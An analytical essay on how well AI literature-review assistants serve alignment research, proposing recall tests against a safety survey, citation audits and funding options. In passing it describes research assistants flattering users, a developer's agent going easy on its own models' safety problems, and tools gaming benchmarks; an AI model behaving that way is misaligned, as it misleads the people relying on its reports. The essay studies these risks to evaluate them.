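Comments are useful for tracing a debate, and *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* suggests that they could also help teach an AI to judge and improve its own ideas. It adds that published documents contain little about the steps researchers took to reach their conclusions.

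How much alignment work is conceptual depends on how one counts. The Shallow review lists about 65 of its roughly 800 links (8%) under theory, and far more under experiments on models. By that count, a tool designed for ordinary machine-learning papers could handle most of a year's output. But the review says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind someone can already write a paper about, so it tends to undercount early conceptual work.

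Conceptual synthesis is also hard to score. In an April 2026 article for Forethought, Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt ask what makes a conceptual clarification "actually clarifying rather than just satisfying". They argue that people are poor judges of this in the moment, so training a model on what users find helpful could easily make it more persuasive without making it more accurate. They also worry that people will adopt such tools before anyone can tell whether they help.

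Checking an AI's output is harder when it does original philosophy than when it reviews literature. If an assistant describes an argument, the person who made it can say whether the description is right. There is no similar check on whether the assistant has identified the most important disagreement in a field, since researchers in that field may not agree on what it is.

### A test that could be run now

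No one appears to have published a measurement of how much alignment research these tools find, or how accurately they describe it. Lau and Golder found low recall in medicine, but that result may not carry over to alignment, because the literature is different and they tested an old version of Elicit. A test on alignment research wouldn't be difficult to run, because the Shallow review could serve as the answer key.

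The survey divides the field into research agendas. Its website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, has an entry for each. For example, the entry for "weak-to-strong generalization", the use of weaker models to supervise stronger ones, explains how the work is supposed to help, names some of the researchers, estimates that 2 to 20 people work on it full time and lists four outputs. A tester could pick about ten agendas with 150 listed outputs between them, making sure to include both experimental and theoretical ones, and then:

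1. Ask Elicit, Consensus and three deep-research agents to find all the work on each agenda from the period the survey covers, and to summarise each item.
2. Calculate each tool's recall separately for arXiv papers, forum posts and company or institute publications. A tool that found 80% of the papers and 5% of the posts would have a gap in its sources, while one that found 40% of each would more likely have a weak search.
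3. Have experts judge any relevant-looking work that the survey lacks, since the tool may be right and the survey incomplete.
4. Compare every summary with its source and record the mistakes, such as an invented result, a changed definition or a claim its author has withdrawn.

With 150 items, a tool that found 60% of them would have a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.04

or four percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a good tool from a bad one, though not two similar ones. If each of the five tools found every item and each summary took ten minutes to check, the checking would take 125 hours, or about three weeks for one person.

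The answer key would need some repair first. Its writers spent only about two hours on each entry and kept about 700 of the more than 2,000 links they collected. They wrote the text themselves but used language models for some tasks. A commenter from AE Studio, an organisation whose work the survey covers, pointed out that one entry gave nonexistent titles for three outputs and a placeholder instead of a web address for a critique. The tester should therefore open every link before using it. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, could help identify missing topics, although its writer also warns of bias towards familiar areas.

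The survey is also on the public web, so an agent could score well by copying it. Blocking the page would help, but the survey may be in newer models' training data. A better method would be to collect the tools' answers shortly before the next annual survey comes out, when no tool could have read or memorised it, and score them against it afterwards. The survey's writers would need to cooperate, and they may not keep to an annual schedule, since they have said they are considering updating it in real time.

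To test how well the tools cover conceptual work, a tester could choose 20 disputed claims and ask each tool for the original argument, the best-known objection and the current position of the person who made the claim. That person could then grade the answers without knowing which tool wrote them. The person who raised the objection should grade them too, because people may be too generous to an account that flatters their own side.

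## What could a philanthropic or safety-motivated funder still add?

Testing the tools on alignment research would take a few weeks of experts' time and no new software, so even a small funder could pay for it. A funder with more money could also build another assistant, audit the existing ones, maintain a collection of alignment writing, or help people use the products already on sale. A funder could also spend nothing and wait for better models. Few grants go specifically to literature review, but several programmes fund related work, and they give some idea of what these options cost.

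### What funders support now

The largest recent programme was Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting six months to two years. It wanted better AI forecasters, tests of whether models reason truthfully and consistently, and tools such as "fact-tracers", which follow a claim back through its sources to where it first appeared.

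The call closed in early February 2026. Later that month, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds. It gave no reason with either notice, so the closure is weak evidence that this work isn't worth funding.

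The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which incubates new projects, has taken a more hands-on approach. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* gave people $25,000–50,000 each to spend 12 weeks in 2025 building pilot versions of AI tools for reasoning and coordination. A commenter on a Forethought article, apparently from FLF, said that several of the projects had continued, some with FLF's support. The commenter didn't name the projects or report any results, so it's unclear whether the fellowship improved literature review. FLF hadn't decided whether to run more fellowships.

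In 2026, FLF held a competition that came closer to addressing how to weigh evidence. FLF's *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* asked for ways to build trustworthy knowledge bases with AI and supplied three test questions: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for you. FLF offered prizes of $5,000–50,000, and by October it had awarded more than $200,000 and said it was still investing in the area.

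Forethought has contributed ideas rather than grants. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) outlines 19 kinds of tool, including one that briefs people on the relevant facts before they make a decision. The part on shared knowledge, *Design Sketches* (2025), suggests a "does the paper actually say that?" button and literature reviews that give more weight to reliable authors.

Smaller programmes overlap slightly with this work. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* includes a tool that labels social-media posts whose claims differ from their sources. Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability* and Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* invite proposals for tools that help groups make decisions, a less closely related goal.

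The people behind the main programmes know each other well. Lukas Finnveden had substantial input into Coefficient Giving's call, and both FLF and Forethought thank Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit for his comments. Agreement among Coefficient Giving, FLF and Forethought that AI tools for reasoning deserve funding should therefore count for less than three independent judgements would.

### The options side by side

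This table applies the four-part test to seven options. The costs are rough, and the reasoning behind them follows.

| Option | Cost | Importance | Would others pay anyway? | Would the gain last? | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another general assistant | Tens of millions of dollars | High | Almost certainly | Not for long | Could speed up AI research |
| Independent audits and benchmarks | About $250,000 a year for citations, more for evidence weighting | High if buyers or developers respond | Partly for citations, rarely for evidence weighting | Only with regular updates | Developers may train for the test |
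| Open corpus of alignment writing | $200,000–300,000 a year | Moderate | Mostly for the text, rarely for expert judgements | Yes, with upkeep | Small |
| Small open checking tools | $5,000–50,000 each | Moderate | Mostly for links, less for claims | Uncertain | Small |
| Help with adoption | $25,000–50,000 per adviser for three months | High if it reaches decision-makers | Partly for researchers, less for officials | If people keep the habit | Could entrench a poor tool |
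| Paying a company to serve a small field | About $150,000 a year | Moderate | Partly | Until the payments stop | Favours one seller |
| Waiting | Nothing now | Depends on what models fix | Not applicable | Not applicable | Loses the record of today's tools |

Funding another general assistant would add little, because private money already supports them. Investors have put $31 million into Elicit alone, more than three times the planned size of Coefficient Giving's whole call, and the large AI developers spend far more. Ai2's OpenScholar already lets outsiders inspect how it works, so a new open system wouldn't fill a gap there either.

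### Paying for audits

In their April 2026 article for Forethought, Finnveden and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggest that organisations with better incentives but less money concentrate on publicly evaluating AI tools for reasoning. Ideally, they would like rich organisations without bad incentives to build the tools, but few organisations are both. Evaluation suits a funder with limited money because it could be cheaper than building a rival tool, and it could give the larger companies a reason to improve theirs.

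The cost of an audit depends mostly on how many claims people check. Suppose an auditor samples 300 cited claims from each of eight products, two people compare every claim with its source, and each comparison takes ten minutes. That comes to

8 × 300 × 2 × 10 minutes = 800 hours

or $48,000 at $60 an hour. If 70% of a product's claims had support, the standard error would be

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.026

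or 2.6 percentage points. (The true error would be somewhat larger, because claims in the same report tend to fail together.) Two rounds a year, plus one full-time organiser and the subscriptions, might cost about $250,000. The hourly rate and checking time are guesses, but the total is comfortably within the range of Coefficient Giving's typical grants.

A funder could add something by paying people to check citation support in current products twice a year. Researchers already publish many tests of citation support, so a funder shouldn't pay for another automated benchmark. Most existing tests run once, use a language model as the judge, and go out of date when the products change. The human checks should start outside medicine, because Wellcome is helping to pay for Cochrane's trial of screening and extraction tools.

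Relying on AI judges also requires knowing whether they are right, a problem that gets worse as the tools improve. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt worry about a regress in which small errors in the early judges grow. People make mistakes too, but a sample they have checked shows how far to trust the automatic grades for the rest.

Evidence weighting is harder to audit because experts may not agree on the answer. COVID's origin is an extreme case. FLF reports that six independent analyses of the same evidence gave results spanning 23 orders of magnitude. An auditor would have to grade work on that question without settling it first.

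There is a way around this for some faults. Forethought suggests "flip tests", which change only the organisation or ideology attached to a position and check whether a model's answer changes when it shouldn't. A tester could adapt the idea to study quality by giving an assistant seven invented studies of a supplement, in which six small studies find that it works and one large, careful trial finds no effect. In a second version, the seven results would stay the same, but one of the positive studies would be the large trial and the negative one would be small. If the assistant weighs evidence, its answer should be much more favourable to the supplement the second time, whereas an assistant that counts papers will give the same answer both times.

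This test works only with tools that accept uploaded documents, and an assistant could pass it by detecting the words "large randomised trial" while missing subtler flaws in real papers. But the test needs no panel of experts and would cost very little.

A flip test could also check whether an AI developer's research agent describes safety problems in the developer's own models more gently than those in a competitor's. Hardly any company would want to publish the results. In Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on an October 2025 talk, Stuhlmüller said he was surprised that so few benchmarks cover this sort of loyalty, or how easily users can push a model into agreeing with them. His company would probably benefit if the large developers scored badly, which is a reason for someone else to run the test.

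Auditors have conflicts of interest too. Coefficient Giving funded Ought, which kept a stake in Elicit after the spin-off, so one of Coefficient Giving's grantees could profit if Elicit scored well. If Coefficient Giving paid for the audit, it would need to disclose this connection and let someone else choose the questions.

An audit helps only while somebody keeps it current. Developers can train on published questions, so each round needs new ones. Coefficient Giving said it would favour evaluations that publish their results on an accessible website and add new models as they come out, because it hoped publicity would start a "race to the top". A grant for a single paper would miss most of that effect.

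### Paying for a corpus

One engineer and a part-time editor could probably keep an open collection of alignment papers, posts and comments up to date for $200,000–300,000 a year. That is a guess based on ordinary salaries. Volunteers have maintained the existing dataset for much less, but its public copy fell behind.

A funder who paid only for copying text into a database would mostly displace work by hobbyists and the large developers, whose agents can already read the public web. A funder would add more by paying people to record what the text doesn't contain. For example, an editor could link a post to the objection that changed its author's mind, or ask three specialists whether an experiment supports its main claim. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt also suggest recording researchers' internal discussions for later use in automating their kind of research. With the researchers' permission,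 this could preserve some of the reasoning that is now lost in private documents and chats.

These records should stay useful whichever model uses them. They could also help train AI systems to do alignment research, which would be beneficial if that research makes AI safer but harmful if it mainly makes AI more capable.

Before paying for any of this, a funder should find out who will use it. Forethought gives the same advice about re-indexing a large collection such as arXiv to show where its claims come from. Five hundred alignment researchers might welcome a better corpus but still ask colleagues what to read.

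### Paying for small tools

FLF's prizes suggest that $5,000–50,000 can buy a useful method or prototype. Another link checker like urlhealth would be a poor use of the money, because companies can easily make their own. A checker that compares claims with sources would be more useful.

Running such a checker may cost more than writing it. Forethought imagines software that flags misleading sentences as someone reads. It assumes 20 sentences to a page, 30 pages an hour, and five calls to a language model per sentence, each using 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process):

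20 × 30 × 5 × 1,000 = 3 million tokens an hour

That would cost at least $1 an hour, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars with an expensive model. This is too much for most people to pay for everything they read. But a 200-sentence report would use a third as many tokens, and even $30 is easy to justify for checking a report that a minister will read.

Tools also need maintenance. QURI, a non-profit that made software for estimating uncertain quantities, stopped new development after about seven years. Its founder felt constrained by computing budgets, was more worried about AI arriving soon, and took a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind. QURI has enough money to keep its main programs running for at least four years, because they are simple and cheap to host. So a small tool can keep running after development stops, but it won't keep up with new models unless someone pays for updates.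 A funder could get around this by giving a checking tool to an organisation that already needs it, such as a journal or an auditor.

### Paying for use

Stuhlmüller told his audience in October 2025 that helping with adoption "might be the most important" thing they could do. Such help would pass the importance test if it reached the right people. For example, a civil servant drafting rules for AI companies may never have used a research tool more specialised than a chatbot, and may not be allowed to upload documents to one.

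Companies already sell these tools to universities and drug firms, and many safety researchers will try a new one within days of its release. Paying for these groups' subscriptions would mostly replace money they would have spent anyway. A funder could probably add more by helping government teams, because a discount doesn't remove their main obstacles, which are security rules, procurement and a lack of time. At the rate of FLF's stipends, an experienced researcher could spend three months helping one such team for $25,000–50,000. The researcher could work on real questions with the officials, show them how to check a claim against its source, and record where the tool misled them.

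Nobody seems to have published a trial of giving teams an adviser. A funder could run one by comparing the quality of evidence in briefings from teams with an adviser and similar teams without one. Without such a comparison, the funder could easily judge the grant a success based only on the number of new users.

A funder could instead pay a company to cover a field that brings in too little revenue. In the earlier invented example, a better index of a small field cost the company $200,000 a year and earned it $50,000. A grant of $150,000 a year would make up the difference. Coefficient Giving let companies apply to its call, but held them to a higher standard than non-profits.

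The company might have improved its coverage anyway, and may let the index go out of date when the payments stop. A contract could reduce both risks. The funder could pay only if independent testers find that the tool's recall on alignment posts rises from, say, 30% to 80%, and require the company to release the list of sources so that competitors can use it. Elicit's web-searching agent may already find more posts than its paper index does, so a funder should measure recall before negotiating.

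### When trust is hard to move

The last two options have a drawback that Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt call "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and wide use makes a tool look more trustworthy, so an early but mediocre product can win many users and keep them after better ones appear. Its owner has commercial reasons to make it promote itself and disparage its rivals. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt also consider a worse case, in which someone builds a supposedly neutral tool to manipulate its users.

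For literature-review assistants, the danger seems real but moderate. Individual researchers can try the same question in two products and cancel one the next month. Institutions find it harder to switch, since a university library may sign a contract for several years and a ministry may approve only one tool. Other companies' AI agents may also call one search service by default, without the user choosing it. If that service missed most forum posts, so would every agent that relied on it, and comparing those agents wouldn't reveal the gap.

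Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt don't conclude that people should hold back, because some tool will get the advantage of being first anyway, and they aren't sure that developing tools earlier makes bad lock-in more likely. They add in a footnote that it might be bad if the people most worried about lock-in left that advantage to others. Their argument is reasonable, but they give no example of a research tool that kept its users after becoming clearly worse than its rivals, so it's hard to say how seriously to take the worry about lock-in.

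An adviser paid by a funder should therefore teach people to compare products instead of promoting one, and should repeat the comparison every year. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt also recommend open systems and inspectable records, so that outsiders can settle disputes about which tools to trust. If everyone adopts a mediocre benchmark, developers will optimise for it, and it could become as entrenched as a poor product.

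### The case for spending nothing

A sceptic can accept that the tools have serious faults and still decline to fund improvements. The companies with the largest budgets keep improving their agents, and a model that can spend hours on a question may find the missing studies, read them and check its own claims even if nobody set out to improve literature review. Stuhlmüller himself asked his audience to consider whether the whole effort would happen automatically as AI progressed, and said he wouldn't want to work on it if the idea was wrong.

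The strongest part of this case is that capable people may be scarcer than money. EA Funds, which makes grants in areas including AI safety, is betting that a lot of new philanthropic money will arrive soon and that the field has too few organisations. Coefficient Giving is looking for founders to take on critical AI safety problems that nobody is currently responsible for. It wrote in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance that it expected to keep increasing its grants in that area during 2026. If money is plentiful and capable founders are scarce, the main sacrifice in running a $250,000 audit is the work its organiser would otherwise have done. QURI's founder faced this choice and decided that working on safety inside an AI company had the higher expected value.

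Past funding has also been unreliable. QURI's founder noted that two funders interested in this kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, both closed fairly quickly. An audit that ends after two rounds would have little influence, so a funder who can't commit for several years may be right not to start one.

Companies replace their products every few months and rarely keep the old versions available. If funders wait and nobody measures how well today's assistants cite and weigh evidence, nobody will be able to find out in 2028 whether they improved. That is a reason to keep a cheap record of their performance, but it doesn't justify a large programme.

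### The case for paying for quality that buyers can't see

The case for spending begins with the fact that customers can't easily judge a report's quality. They can see that it is long, arrived quickly and has working links, but it would take them hours of reading to find that a third of its claims go beyond their sources or that it treated a bad trial as a good one. Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it; car repairs and dietary supplements are common examples. Sellers of such goods tend to supply too little of the hidden quality, because it costs them money and buyers can't tell the difference.

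A small calculation shows how this could happen even when customers want the improvement. Let N be the number of subscribers, v the extra amount each would pay per year for more accurate reports, q the share who can tell whether the reports are more accurate, and C the yearly cost of making them so. The improvement pays for itself if

N × v × q > C

If N is 100,000, v is $50 and C is $1 million, the improvement is worth $5 million a year to subscribers, five times its cost. But if only 10% of them can tell the difference, the company earns an extra $500,000 and loses money. If a public audit raised q to 30%, the company would earn an extra $1.5 million, so it would make the improvement. The funder's $250,000 audit would then have caused the company to spend $1 million of its own money, adding to company spending instead of displacing it.

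Coefficient Giving based its call on a similar expectation. It predicted that AI companies would stop their research assistants from inventing papers, but that many subtler errors and biases would remain because they don't hurt sales. It thought market forces might even encourage flattery, since users often enjoy answers that agree with them. Users could therefore be very satisfied with a review assistant that slightly overstates the evidence for what they hoped to hear.

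This argument is weaker where buyers can judge quality, as some can quite well. A drug company can have its own experts check a sample of the output, and other customers share any improvements that follow. Quality that is hard to see is therefore most likely to stay low where large customers don't care about it, such as in how a tool treats forum arguments or how fair an AI developer is about its own products.

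An audit that nobody reads leaves q at 10%. Forethought admits that most people won't look up such scores, and would aim them at journalists and other influential readers. University libraries might be a better audience, because they already compare products before buying, and one librarian who reads the results can decide which assistant thousands of students and researchers get.

### Which facts would decide it

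Much of this disagreement is about measurable questions. It would be most useful to measure whether citation support and evidence weighting improve without outside pressure. Running the same audit twice, a year apart, would give a first answer. If the share of supported claims rose from 60% to 90% across most products before anyone publicised the scores, the sceptic would be right about citations. If it stayed at 60% while reports grew longer and more persuasive, the case for continued audits would be much stronger.

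It also matters whether anyone would act on the audit results. Before the first audit, a funder could ask 20 libraries and government departments which scores would make them change supplier, then check afterwards whether any did. The funder could also track how developers respond. A company that fixes a fault within weeks of its publication needed the information or the embarrassment, unless it had already scheduled the fix.

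Whether to fund the corpus and the payments to companies depends on what share of the relevant alignment writing general agents already find. If they find 90% of the relevant posts, a better index would add little, though expert judgements about those posts could still be worth recording. If they find only 20%, the index becomes a serious option.

The hardest thing to learn is whether better reviews would change any important decision. A funder could interview safety researchers and officials to learn how often they rely on these tools, for what, and whether they have caught errors that mattered. FLF is an obvious place to look because it expects to use such tools in setting its own strategy and thinks great work could move millions of dollars a year. It could record what it intends to fund before and after reading an AI-assisted review, then have someone check whether the review's evidence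 justified any change.
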